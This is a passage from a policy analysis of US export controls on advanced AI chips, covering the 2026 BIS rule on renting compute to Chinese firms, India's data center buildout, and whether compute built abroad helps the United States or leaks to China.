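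### Did the 2023 rule already cover renting?

In the introduction to the new rule, BIS asserted that some rentals to Chinese companies had needed a license since 2023. If that is correct, companies that thought they were using a loophole may have been breaking the law for three years.

The 2023 rule required a license for advanced chips shipped "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now interprets that phrase to include chips shipped to another company if a Chinese company bought them indirectly or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, with more than half of the data center's computing power. BIS advised companies in violation to report themselves.

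The older requirement and the new one can give different answers for the same site, assuming that all the chips are H100s and that one Chinese company is the tenant:

| Chips at the site | Chips rented to the Chinese company | Above 12 million TPP? | More than half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,900 | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 700 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 7,000 | Yes | Yes |

Earlier in November, Nvidia told data center operators about its policy of limiting Chinese customers to 49%, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. This limit would keep a data center just below the older test, but it doesn't protect a large site from the new one, because 49% of 10,000 H100s is more than six times the new threshold.

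BIS's earlier guidance is the main evidence against its claim. In January 2009, BIS issued an opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider doesn't ship or transmit any "commodity, software, or technology to the user". Wiley Rein concludes that export controls did not bar such rentals before November 2026.

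BIS can answer that the opinion was about the service and the 2023 rule is about the shipment. If a supplier sent 10,000 chips to Malaysia knowing that ByteDance would use 7,000 of them, it plausibly shipped them for ByteDance. That argument is much weaker if ByteDance became a tenant after the shipment, because the supplier would have shipped the chips for the cloud company's general business.

Guidance the Commerce Department issued earlier in 2026 also suggests that officials didn't think the law already covered renting. The department said it would enforce license requirements for companies headquartered in China even when they were located elsewhere. But the guidance didn't require data centers to stop using the chips they had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

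The Remote Access Security Act is a bill that would extend export controls to people who use American technology over a network. Representative Michael Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced it, saying that physical export controls didn't apply to remote access. BIS supported the bill and the House passed it, but it will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it too.

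The bill's history creates problems for the new rule and for BIS's claim about 2023. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, reexports and transfers of items. WilmerHale questions whether that covers a foreign company that rents out computing time on chips it already has. BIS avoids this question by defining the change of customer as a "transfer", although the chips stay in the same rack with the same owner.

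The requirement for new shipments has a stronger legal basis. BIS has long restricted exports according to how the buyer will use them, and a seller that knows the buyer will rent the chips to a Chinese company is aware of such a use. The demand that operators get a license to continue existing rentals is the most doubtful part, and the claim about past conduct is nearly as uncertain. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

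A court may not settle the matter soon. The 2018 law exempts most BIS decisions from the usual procedures for challenging federal rules, so the most likely test is a company contesting a BIS penalty. Until then, the uncertainty gives BIS leverage, because a cloud company that wants to keep buying Nvidia chips has a strong reason to drop a Chinese tenant even if its lawyers think it would win. Congress could remove much of the doubt by passing the bill, though a new law wouldn't necessarily make earlier rentals illegal.

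### Compliance costs

Holland & Knight expects a significant compliance burden for chip designers, exporters, data center operators and cloud companies. The checks cover small customers too, because rentals that are harmless separately may have to be added together. Katten advises lenders to examine data centers' tenants, since a data center that loses its chip supply may not repay its loans.

These costs should be manageable for the largest deals. A cloud company that builds a cluster for one tenant already knows who that tenant is, and the contract is worth far more than the cost of checking the tenant's ownership. Checking is harder for smaller cloud companies with thousands of customers and several layers of resellers. Some may refuse all Chinese customers, including those the rule would allow, because that is cheaper than tracking them.

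### Can BIS enforce it?

BIS took more than two years after opening an investigation to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which raises doubts about whether it can monitor rentals around the world. Renting is also harder to detect than smuggling, since the hardware stays where the owner said it would be. The licenses for Southeast Asia and Brazil will add to the agency's work.

But BIS might need only a few dozen investigations to cover much of the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Earlier estimates imply that they rent about 670,000 H100-equivalents. If the average deal were as large as Datasection's with Tencent, about 35,000 H100-equivalents, there would be around 19 deals. The real number must be higher, because many deals are smaller. Large clusters also need financing, power and thousands of chips from a few suppliers, so many people know about them.

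BIS could plausibly stop a large cluster like the one ByteDance planned in Malaysia, but it will probably miss many customers that rent a few hundred chips through a front company.

### A push toward Chinese chips?

Nvidia, which has an obvious interest in the sales, lobbied against the rule and argued that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States. Chinese developers who rent Nvidia chips write software for those chips and pay companies that buy from Nvidia. If they lose access, they have a stronger reason to adapt their models to Huawei's chips, and their money could help Huawei expand.

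Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could rise from a quarter of China's AI computing capacity at the end of 2026 to a third a year later. Singh also cites Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If he is right, leading Chinese developers still prefer American hardware, though his claim doesn't show whether they rented the chips or used smuggled ones.

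For now, Huawei makes too few chips to replace what Chinese companies might lose, and Chinese customers already want more than they can get. More demand would raise prices and encourage investment, but Huawei still couldn't quickly get the factories and equipment it needs. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories, because it gives those factories fewer ways to show that a chip isn't subject to control.

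The objection is stronger over a longer period. If restrictions guarantee Chinese chipmakers a market for five or ten years, those companies may produce better chips than they otherwise would have. But the Chinese government was promoting domestic chips long before this rule, so the rule would account for only part of the improvement.

In the short run, Chinese developers who lose rented capacity are more likely to look for other Nvidia chips. They could apply to buy H200s under the January 2026 policy, rent in the United States, divide their work among small sites or turn to smugglers. Smuggling could become more profitable as renting becomes harder. Each smuggled chip that replaced a rented one would leave Washington worse off, because it can cut off a tenant but can't easily recover a server in Shenzhen. The rule would still reduce China's total computing power if smugglers could replace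 only part of the lost capacity.

China's government has also objected. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and promised necessary measures in response, according to Global News, but didn't say what they would be. Trump left for Asia on the day BIS released the rule, expecting to meet Xi Jinping. Since BIS can approve any rental case by case, Washington could make concessions to Beijing through licenses without changing the rule.

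## India: a large buildout with few special conditions

Exporters can send advanced American AI chips to India without a license for most uses. They can't do this for Saudi Arabia, and since November 2026 they can do it for Malaysia only when the recipient is American. India has made little use of this access so far. Its largest AI project, a 1-gigawatt Google site, won't open before 2028, and the AI chips in India that companies and the government have publicly accounted for make up about half a percent of world AI compute.

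### What companies are building

Google's largest data center project outside the United States is in Visakhapatnam, a port city in Andhra Pradesh, according to Mint's *Inside Google’s Vizag data centre* (2026). Google announced it in October 2025, broke ground in April 2026 and plans to spend $15 billion by 2030. In August 2026, Google executive Alexander Smith said the first phase needed another 24 to 30 months of construction and the whole site should be running within five years, according to Rediff's *Google's Vizag AI Hub* (2026). The longer estimate runs to February 2029, so Google's target of late 2028 leaves little room for delay. The Indian companies AdaniConneX and Nxtra, an Airtel subsidiary, are leading construction on three campuses, according to Deccan Herald.

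A smaller project in Jamnagar, on the west coast, is much closer to opening. Reliance Industries, the conglomerate that owns the phone company Jio, plans to have the first 120 megawatts running by the end of 2026. Business Standard's *Reliance Intelligence bets big on AI with Jamnagar compute platform* reports that the site's first Nvidia GB300 chips will match the computing power of more than 75,000 H100s, and that the site can grow to the equivalent of more than 200,000.

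Reliance calculated the first of those figures "on an AI inference basis", meaning for running finished models, according to Financial Express' *Ambani lays out sovereign AI, satellite playbook*. That basis flatters new chips, which are especially fast at the low-precision arithmetic that suits inference. At 2.3 kilowatts per chip, the rate in Humain's October order, 120 megawatts could power about 52,000 GB300s. By the 16-bit measure used earlier for the UAE, those chips equal around 120,000 H100s rather than 200,000, and the initial fleet would equal about 45,000 to 50,000.

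Reliance is also building a 168-megawatt data center in Jamnagar for Meta. Reliance will run the building, and Meta will lease capacity for its "global infrastructure", so the site won't mainly serve Indian customers, according to The Pioneer's *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre* (2026).

OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to become the first customer of HyperVault, the data center business of the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services. OpenAI would start with 100 megawatts and could expand to 1 gigawatt.

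Microsoft and Amazon have mostly announced sums of money, which can't be converted into numbers of chips. In January 2025, Microsoft promised $3 billion over two years for cloud and AI infrastructure, including a fourth group of Indian data centers, according to Business Standard's *US chip export curbs raise concerns for India's AI growth, infrastructure*. It pledged another $17.5 billion that December. In the same week, Amazon pledged more than $35 billion by 2030 across all its Indian businesses, including online retail.

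| Project | Owner and main user | Power | Chips | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-subsidized pool | Private cloud companies; Indian startups and researchers | Not stated | More than 45,000, from several makers | Available |
| Reliance, Jamnagar | Reliance; Indian businesses and consumers | 120 MW | Nvidia GB300, about 52,000 when full | Due by the end of 2026 |
| Meta, Jamnagar | Reliance owns the site; Meta leases it | 168 MW | Not stated | Due by mid-2028 |
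| Google, Visakhapatnam | Google | 1 GW | Not stated | Under construction, first phase due in late 2028 |
| OpenAI and Tata | Tata owns the site; OpenAI rents | 100 MW at first | Not stated | Agreed |

Only the pool in the first row is clearly operating. If its chips are as powerful as H100s on average, they make up less than 0.3% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted worldwide. Reliance said in June that it was bringing its initial fleet into operation, which would raise the total to about 95,000, or 0.6%. That total is about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for a single campus in Johor. India's true total is higher, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google also run cloud services there and don't publish how many AI chips they use for them.

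Yotta, an Indian cloud company, has another large fleet. In February 2026 it was building a service on more than 20,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips, according to ServerNews' *Власти Индии закупят ещё 20 тыс. ускорителей NVIDIA*. Yotta also works with the government program, so adding its chips to the total could count some of them twice.

### The IndiaAI Mission

The Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees, about $1.14 billion, over five years. The mission first planned for 10,000 chips. By June 2026 its pool had passed 45,000 chips, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026).

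Private companies, not the government, buy these chips, and the mission pays part of the bill when Indian startups, researchers and public bodies rent them, according to The Indian Express' *India’s GPU capacity may triple to 100,000 by 2026-end* (2026). Customers pay around 65 rupees, or $0.72, per chip per hour. Abhishek Singh, who heads the mission, expected the pool to reach about 100,000 chips by the end of 2026. That would have required it to more than double in the second half of the year.

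Approved projects account for only a small part of the pool. By August 2026, the government had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects, according to the news agency ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Divided among 45,000 chips, that is 207 hours each, or less than nine days of continuous use. The figure may leave out the companies that the mission pays to develop large models, but it suggests the chip owners have plenty of time to sell to others.

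Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that companies that won bids to supply the pool will probably also sell capacity abroad. A chip that the government describes as part of India's shared AI infrastructure could therefore be used mostly by a foreign customer.

The models that have come out of the mission are small by the standards of the leading labs. EKA-1, which the government unveiled in autumn 2026, has 26 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and its developer trained it on 7.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token:

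6 × 26 billion × 7.5 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 operations

That is about 6% of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and half of what a Chinese company could do in 90 days on 758 H100s, the new American limit on renting. The two other models unveiled with EKA-1 are smaller, and their developer trained them on Google's chips through its cloud.

### Power, water and money

Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, who thinks India's main problem is "grid modernisation and the physical ability to host compute". Google's schedule supports his view. Smith said the company has to finish the cables, renewable power, transmission lines and buildings at the same time, and a delay to any of them could leave the others idle.

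Solar power adds a difficulty, because data centers run all night. Meta is backing nearly 1 gigawatt of renewable energy in India, while its site in Jamnagar needs 168 megawatts. Solar and wind farms produce perhaps a quarter of their maximum output on average, so 1 gigawatt would supply around 250 megawatts, though not always when the site needs it. Reliance's solar and wind hub in Kutch should eventually generate more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, according to Mathur in *Reliance's AI strategy bets on compute, power and connectivity at scale*. A constant 120-megawatt load would use less than 3% of that, but Reliance will still need batteries or the grid after dark.

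Water matters most in Visakhapatnam, where residents fear the environmental effects of the Google site, according to The New Indian Express' *Power, water, jobs* (2026). Google says it will cool the site with air and use about as much water as a corporate office. Air cooling generally takes more electricity than evaporating water, so this choice saves water but adds to the load on the grid. In August, the Andhra Pradesh High Court refused to stop construction but ordered the state government to produce the project's paperwork. Google sped up its approvals by applying for land, power and other clearances together, and a judgment against any of them could slow the work. In Jamnagar, Meta and Reliance avoid the water problem by using desalinated seawater.

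Private companies will pay for nearly all of the buildout. The government's IndiaAI Mission has set aside 4,563 crore rupees for computing, about $500 million. At the expected cost of Stargate UAE, $30 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 17 megawatts. Google's $15 billion is half the expected cost of Stargate UAE for the same amount of power. This may be because Google designs many of its own chips and has Indian partners for the buildings. The $15 billion may also not cover all the chips needed to fill the site.

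### How India got out of the chip license requirement

India's position in American export rules improved years before AI chips became an issue. In January 2011, BIS removed India from Country Groups D:2, D:3 and D:4, which cover nuclear weapons, chemical and biological weapons, and missile concerns. In 2018, BIS put India in A:5, the group of close partners, citing the two countries' strategic partnership. India got this status although it did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, one of four international export-control groups listed in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2024).

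The chip rules, as expanded in 2023, covered countries in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 unless they were also in A:5 or A:6, according to Mondaq's *Overview Of BIS's Interim Final Rules, Export Controls For Advanced Computing* (2023). India was in none of those D groups by then, so the rules didn't apply to it and it didn't need the A:5 exception. The UAE was in D:4 until 2026, and when it moved to A:5, BIS reimposed the chip license requirement on it by name, which BIS hasn't done to India.

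The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put India in the capped middle tier, which briefly threatened to end its advantage. Business Standard's *US restrictions on exports of AI chips likely to hurt India* reported that American experts attributed this placement to India's perceived closeness to Russia and doubts about its ability to control the technology. A company with special authorization could have imported the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in 2025, with the limit rising to 270,000 in 2026 and 320,000 in 2027.

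Later plans suggest that these caps would have constrained Google more than Reliance, although Ashok Chandak, the president of an Indian electronics industry association, had said they would hurt Indian companies while leaving American ones free. Reliance's first phase, at 120,000 H100-equivalents, would have fit under the cap for 2026. Google would have had more trouble because American cloud companies could keep no more than 7% of their AI computing power in a country like India. A gigawatt site filled with the chips in use in January 2026 could hold up to 1.5 million H100-equivalents. To keep that within 7% of its total, Google would have needed more than 21 million worldwide, more than the whole world had. Google's fleet will be much larger by the time the site is full, but the rule could still have forced the company to build more slowly or elsewhere.

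BIS removed the unenforced caps in November 2026 and left India off its new list of five countries that need licenses. Fedasiuk said that the Southeast Asian countries on that list had served as hubs for smuggling or for renting to Chinese labs. According to the White House, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. Fedasiuk added that India belongs to Pax Silica and that its problems so far have involved electricity more than smuggling.

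### What still needs a license

India's exemption does not cover companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China. A supplier needs a license to send them advanced AI chips, even if they take delivery in Mumbai. BIS confirmed this in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. End-use controls and the Entity List also apply.

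The November rule on renting applies to India too. If Yotta or another Indian cloud company rented more than the equivalent of about 758 H100s to a Chinese customer, it would need a license, even if the chips had been in its data center for years. That threshold is under 2% of the subsidized pool, so an Indian company that wants to sell capacity to global firms has to know who those firms are. Suppliers to India have the same duties to warn and check their customers as suppliers elsewhere.

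Suppliers to India don't have to file the monthly reports that BIS requires for license-free shipments to Malaysia. The US government therefore gets less regular information about chips going to India than about chips going to Oracle in Johor.

American rules also apply to what India exports. Indian companies already assemble AI servers, and in December 2026 Google and the Andhra Pradesh government announced plans for more hardware assembly around the Visakhapatnam site, according to The New Indian Express' *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a chip under US export controls stays under US jurisdiction inside a foreign-made server. A factory in Visakhapatnam would therefore need an American license to ship AI servers to Riyadh.

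Washington could end India's exemption without new legislation by adding the country to the November list.

### Servers sent to Russia

The best-documented case of diversion through India involved Russia, not China. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that Shreya Life Sciences, a pharmaceutical company in Mumbai, had exported 1,111 Dell servers to Russia between April and August of that year, for about $300 million. Dell designed the model for AI, with space for eight top-end chips from Nvidia or AMD, so the servers could have held up to 8,888 chips.

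The evidence comes from trade records, which list the servers' model and price but can't prove what was inside. The price works out to $270,000 per server, which suggests that the chips were included, since Megaspeed agreed to pay about $244,000 for each of its H100 servers. Russia is under a US arms embargo, so sending it such chips without a license would break US rules.

The case shows that a company in India could send large numbers of restricted servers to a country that Washington had cut off, so the doubts about Indian controls in 2025 had some basis. But one exporter doesn't make India a smuggling hub, and Fedasiuk's remark that transshipment isn't the main concern was about what people have observed "so far". The case is also weak evidence about shipments to China, because India trades willingly with Russia but has a hostile border with China.

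### A partner that doesn't want to depend on anyone

Indian governments describe their foreign policy as strategic autonomy, which means cooperating with several powers without joining an alliance that would oblige India to go to war. India has been a Major Defense Partner of the United States since 2016, but it bought most of its weapons from Russia for decades.

India's rivalry with China is the strongest reason to expect that Chinese companies won't get much Indian compute. After Chinese and Indian soldiers killed each other on the border in June 2020, India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. It had already begun to require government approval for investment from neighboring countries, which in practice mainly affected China. A data center that openly hosted ByteDance would be politically awkward in India in a way that it never was in Malaysia. But neither measure directly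 covered renting computing time, so a Chinese company using a foreign middleman might escape notice.

India's relations with Washington have been less steady than the export rules suggest. In August 2025 the Trump administration raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50%, half of it as a penalty for buying Russian oil. By February 2026 the two governments had agreed on a trade framework that covers AI chips and other data center equipment. India said it intended to buy $500 billion worth of American energy, aircraft, technology and other goods over five years. It joined Pax Silica the same month. BIS did not change India's access to chips during the tariff dispute, which is modest evidence that Washington treats tariffs and chip exports separately.

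India also wants AI infrastructure that no foreign government can shut off, but is far from having any. In March 2026 the electronics ministry wrote that advanced AI chips are "primarily manufactured in one country", according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Tata is building a chip factory in Gujarat for 28-nanometer and older technology, several generations behind the technology an H100 requires. India can own more data centers, develop its own models and perhaps design its own chips within a decade, but its companies will have to buy chips that Washington controls for as long as they want the best hardware.

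### Who would decide in a crisis

American companies would use most of the new capacity. Google, Meta and OpenAI account for 91% of the roughly 1.4 gigawatts in the table. They would decide what runs on the chips from day to day. That work could serve users outside India, since Google is laying undersea cables from Visakhapatnam toward Singapore, Australia, the Middle East and Europe.

But the Indian government would have considerable leverage in an emergency, because it has authority over the land, the electricity and the cable landings. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, has said that the Google hub and its cables will become "critical national infrastructure". The government might therefore object if Google used the whole site for an American research project while Indian banks and hospitals needed computing power. Google could then face conflicting demands from the Indian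 and American governments.

Reliance will manage the power, network and daily operations at Meta's site in Jamnagar, so Meta couldn't keep its servers running there without Reliance's cooperation. Reliance also works closely with Google and Meta on its consumer products and needs Nvidia to supply its own chips. It has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with both Washington and New Delhi.

The Indian state directly controls very little AI compute. It subsidizes the chips in the IndiaAI pool for certain users but doesn't own them. Singh said that the government has to keep its own AI work on machines it owns, and that it was seeking more of them. *India Expands Supercomputing to Boost AI, Weather, and Scientific Research* (Mehta, 2026) reports that a national program has deployed 40 supercomputers, for weather forecasting and science as well as AI. The government has also ordered an AI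 system of 1.1 exaflops, or 1.1 billion billion operations per second. If that figure refers to 16-bit operations, the system equals about 1,100 H100s, roughly 1% of what Reliance's first phase could hold.

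## Does this compute strengthen the United States, stay neutral or leak to China?

The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and India all depend on American chips but differ in who owns and who rents them. The table compares the four countries on the five questions of control, with separate rows for who can stop the supply of new chips and who can stop the service. It includes some projects that companies have only agreed on or started building, because few of the largest sites are open.

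| Question | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Malaysia | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the chips? | Mostly Nvidia | Nvidia and AMD | Mostly Nvidia | Nvidia, and probably Google for its own site |
| Who owns them? | G42 and American cloud companies | Humain, later also Amazon | American cloud companies and Asian ones such as Aolani | Indian companies, later also Google and Meta |
| What hold does the host government have? | The president's brother controls G42 | The crown prince chairs Humain | It approves land and power | It has authority over land, power and cable landings |
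| Who uses them? | Emirati agencies and businesses, later probably OpenAI | Saudi agencies and companies, later an American client | American companies, their customers and Chinese companies | Indian startups and researchers, later Google, Meta and OpenAI |
| Who can stop new chips? | BIS, by letting G42's approval lapse in April 2027 | BIS, by revoking or refusing a license | BIS, by refusing licenses to non-American buyers | BIS, by adding India to its list of license countries |
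| Who can stop the service? | G42, the cloud companies and the government | Humain and the government | Cloud companies, landlords and the government | Site operators such as Reliance, and the government |

BIS can block new chip exports to all four countries, but local companies control most of the data centers. Khazna, which is majority-owned by G42, is building Stargate UAE, a project with four American partners. Khazna already runs 29 data centers in the country, according to the BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'*.

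### The three answers

*AI Arrives in the Middle East*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, takes one of the most favorable views of the May 2025 Gulf agreements. It argues that the deals increase the compute available to the United States because the Gulf states bring capital and relieve the shortage of power. Mohammed Soliman made a similar point in a story carried by KVIA, a Texas television station. He saw no immediate solution inside the United States because energy infrastructure takes capital, land and time.

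Others expect the main benefit to be influence. CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) argues that the country that leads in deploying compute worldwide will have "critical leverage over the rules and norms governing its use". War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) describes each chip or cloud deal as a way to tie a partner to one side's technology and lock out the other.

The case for neutrality starts with what the hosts want. Gulf governments see AI as a way to move their economies beyond oil, according to Al Majalla's *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy*, and they don't rely on a single partner to do it. According to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, the UAE accepted American conditions on G42's technology partners, but it has also invested in the French developer Mistral and experimented with model designs derived from Alibaba's. Soliman partly supports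 this view, telling EnterpriseAM that the Gulf is building itself into America's compute network to gain "growing autonomy that no single external power can fully gatekeep".

People who expect leaks point to the same mixed loyalties. Georgia Adamson of CSIS told The Cipher Brief that the UAE and Saudi Arabia have deep ties to China. She said many people in Washington argue that sending chips there could give China a back door to advanced compute. Leading Democrats in Congress wrote in May 2025 that the deals were "an immediate national security threat" without enforceable protections.

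Renting computing power to Chinese companies may have had some value for Washington. Before the November 2026 rule, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that the US government might have left cloud access open on purpose. The access let Washington see what Chinese companies were doing, kept customers for American firms and preserved leverage for later. But how much Washington can see depends on who runs the cloud. A Malaysian company that rented Nvidia chips to ByteDance had no general duty to tell Washington what ByteDance did with them.

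A single data center can strengthen the United States, stay neutral and leak computing power to China at the same time. If Microsoft ran its own servers in one hall of a data center in Johor, Malaysia, while a Malaysian bank rented the second hall and ByteDance rented the third, the building would serve all three countries, and its effect would change whenever its leases did. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said in the story on KVIA that the risks are more limited where American companies run the data centers. If Saudi or Emirati companies receive the chips without safeguards, he said, their governments could use them for purposes such as autonomous weapons research. Washington did not intend that kind of use, even though it would not be a leak to China.

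### Does a site abroad add compute or only move it?

Supporters and critics of the Gulf deals disagree about what is scarce, with SemiAnalysis emphasizing power and critics emphasizing chips. *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, an essay on the site LCRS Politica, argues that every major AI company is trying to buy every chip it can find, so sales to Gulf companies take chips away from American companies. Even if only American companies could build in the Gulf, the essay adds, cheap energy and capital there would pressure all of them to move abroad.

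An invented example shows how both can be partly right. Suppose chipmakers deliver 100 chips, American data centers have power for 90, and a new Gulf site has power for 30. Without the Gulf site, 90 chips run and 10 wait in storage. If the Gulf site fills up first, it takes 30, the other 70 go to the United States, and all 100 run. The site has added 10 running chips to the world total and moved 20 out of the United States. As a formula:

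chips added = min(chips, US power + Gulf power) − min(chips, US power)

If the American data centers had power for all 100 chips, the Gulf site would add nothing and move 30.

Whether American users gain or lose depends on who rents the Gulf chips. They had 90 chips before the site opened. Afterward they have 70 plus whatever they rent in the Gulf, so to break even they need 20 of the 30 chips there, or two-thirds. With no power shortage at home, they would need all 30. For comparison, Humain's October order with Nvidia would give an American client about 60% of the capacity, and up to two-thirds of Qatar's chips are for American-owned data centers. Deals like these help American users only if a power shortage at home would otherwise leave chips idle.

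There is strong evidence that computing power is scarce, but it doesn't show whether chips or electricity are in short supply. CNAS (2026) reports that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, costs more now than it did several years ago, and that Anthropic tightened its usage limits at peak hours. A shortage of either chips or electricity would raise rental prices.

A better test is whether chips are waiting for power. Developers typically take delivery of chips at the end of construction, according to a Carnegie Endowment paper, *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). That suggests few chips are waiting now, although *The Compute Coalition* warns that fixed delivery schedules could leave some in warehouses later. If few are waiting, chip production limits the world's total compute and power mainly determines where the chips go, so a Gulf site mostly moves compute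 from elsewhere rather than adding to the total.

The paper also weakens the claim that the Gulf offers power much sooner. It estimates that a large data center takes about 22 months to go from project approval to running chips in the UAE, and 24 in the United States. In its financial model of a 100-megawatt site, a year's delay costs an American owner about $550 million, or 5.5% of the site's lifetime value, so a two-month delay would cost around $100 million, or 1%.

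But the American average could get worse. If projects in the United States took a year longer, the country would fall from second to fifth of the ten countries in the model, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that some counties have already suspended new data centers and that bills for statewide bans are advancing in several legislatures.

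War could cancel the UAE's advantage too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a six-month delay, higher building costs and modest insurance premiums would put returns in the UAE 1.7% below those in the United States. A prolonged war would put them 7.8% below, assuming war insurance costs 1% of capital spending a year. But one estimate the paper cites put the price of war insurance in the Gulf at $5 million per $100 million of coverage after the fighting began. If owners had to pay that every year on the full value of a site, insurance would cost five times what the scenario assumes.

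Speed explains even less of the data center construction in India. OpenAI powered up the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months, while the American company Colt took six years from buying land to opening a smaller data center in Mumbai. Companies build in India for other reasons, such as its large market. Brookings notes that running models close to their users improves response times, whereas training can happen almost anywhere. A site in Texas would therefore have been hard to substitute for some of the capacity in India.

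The critics have the better argument on total compute for now. But American developers wouldn't necessarily lose, because they could rent much of the compute that moves abroad.

### Would Huawei fill the gap?

The Trump administration split over this question in 2025. Officials close to the technology industry seemed more likely to believe that China was ready to supply any country Washington refused, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*. Officials more hostile to China doubted the size and speed of the deals.

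Huawei's production in 2026 is far too small to replace American chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that the company aims to make about 750,000 of its main AI chip, the Ascend 950PR, this year. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found an earlier model, the 910C, performs 60% as well as an H100. If the 950PR does about the same, Huawei's whole target comes to 450,000 H100-equivalents, less than Epoch AI's estimate of 584,000 for the Nusajaya campus in Johor alone. Even if each 950PR matched an H100, a year's output would be less than 5% of the world total that Stanford HAI counted.

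Most of those chips will stay in China. Huawei's Eric Xu acknowledged that the company lacks the capacity to meet demand even there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. He said Huawei gives Chinese customers priority and has no plans yet to expand abroad, though it supplies a limited number of foreign customers.

A few foreign contracts could still matter politically. Malaysia was leaning toward Huawei's 910C for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) government AI project, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. Malaysia's would be the first foreign government known to have officially chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones. Huawei was also competing to build an AI data center for Egypt's government, and the Trump administration was working on a counterbid. Huawei had similar ambitions in Latin America, according to *Huawei considering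 deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026).

The Malaysian project would be small. Huawei's revenue forecast of $12 billion implies a price of about $16,000 per 950PR. At that price, the project's entire $494 million budget would buy about 31,000 chips, equivalent to about 19,000 H100s. That is about 3% of the Nusajaya estimate, and even at half the price it would be about 6%. A government could put its sensitive data on Huawei's chips while nearly all the private data centers in the country ran on Nvidia's.

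Washington could refuse most third-country buyers this year without Chinese chips replacing what they lost. By 2030 that may no longer be true. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures Huawei's chips, wants to reach 100,000 advanced wafers a month within about two years and 500,000 by 2030, according to Tom's Hardware. It may miss these targets, because it gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does and American controls limit the equipment it can buy. But if it came close, buyers who felt mistreated in 2026 could buy Chinese chips instead.

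### Who gains influence over whom?

American control of chips has already changed what some companies do. G42 gave up Huawei equipment and its ByteDance stake, Humain promised never to buy from Huawei, and Malaysia told data centers not to host companies that BIS had blacklisted. In each case, companies wanted chips that no one else could supply in the same quantity.

The effect on governments is weaker. Saudi Arabia kept Huawei's cloud region while its main AI company avoided Huawei. Malaysia considered Huawei for its own project even though American officials had warned the year before that using Huawei's 910C chip could violate US export rules. A person familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg that the Malaysian government saw the decision as purely commercial.

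Washington may also lose influence by using it. In April, CNAS (2026) warned that many governments fear American "kill switches", which would let a US company or official turn off technology they depend on. It thinks these fears may be exaggerated, but expects some governments to choose more accommodating suppliers if the United States ignores their concerns. Abrupt changes in chip rules give those governments more reason to worry.

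The Institute for Progress's *America's AI Exports Program* recommends that the US government favor cloud services run by American companies, because they are more secure than hardware alone and give customers recurring value that makes them harder to give up. A ministry that keeps its records and applications in an American cloud would have to rebuild much of its system to leave, while one that buys Nvidia chips can run any software on them.

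Switching to Huawei's chips has also become easier. Engineers at Huawei's chip unit said the software obstacles to using its hardware had shrunk over the past 18 months, according to ServerNews. They have an interest in saying so, but Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek optimized its V4 model for Huawei's chips and software before releasing it in April 2026.

Brookings warns that if much of America's AI infrastructure moved abroad, host governments could use it as leverage in a diplomatic dispute, and relocating it would be expensive. It compares this reliance with the world's dependence on Taiwanese chip factories, though it doesn't expect AI infrastructure to become as concentrated. The United States might also have to commit forces to defend the sites.

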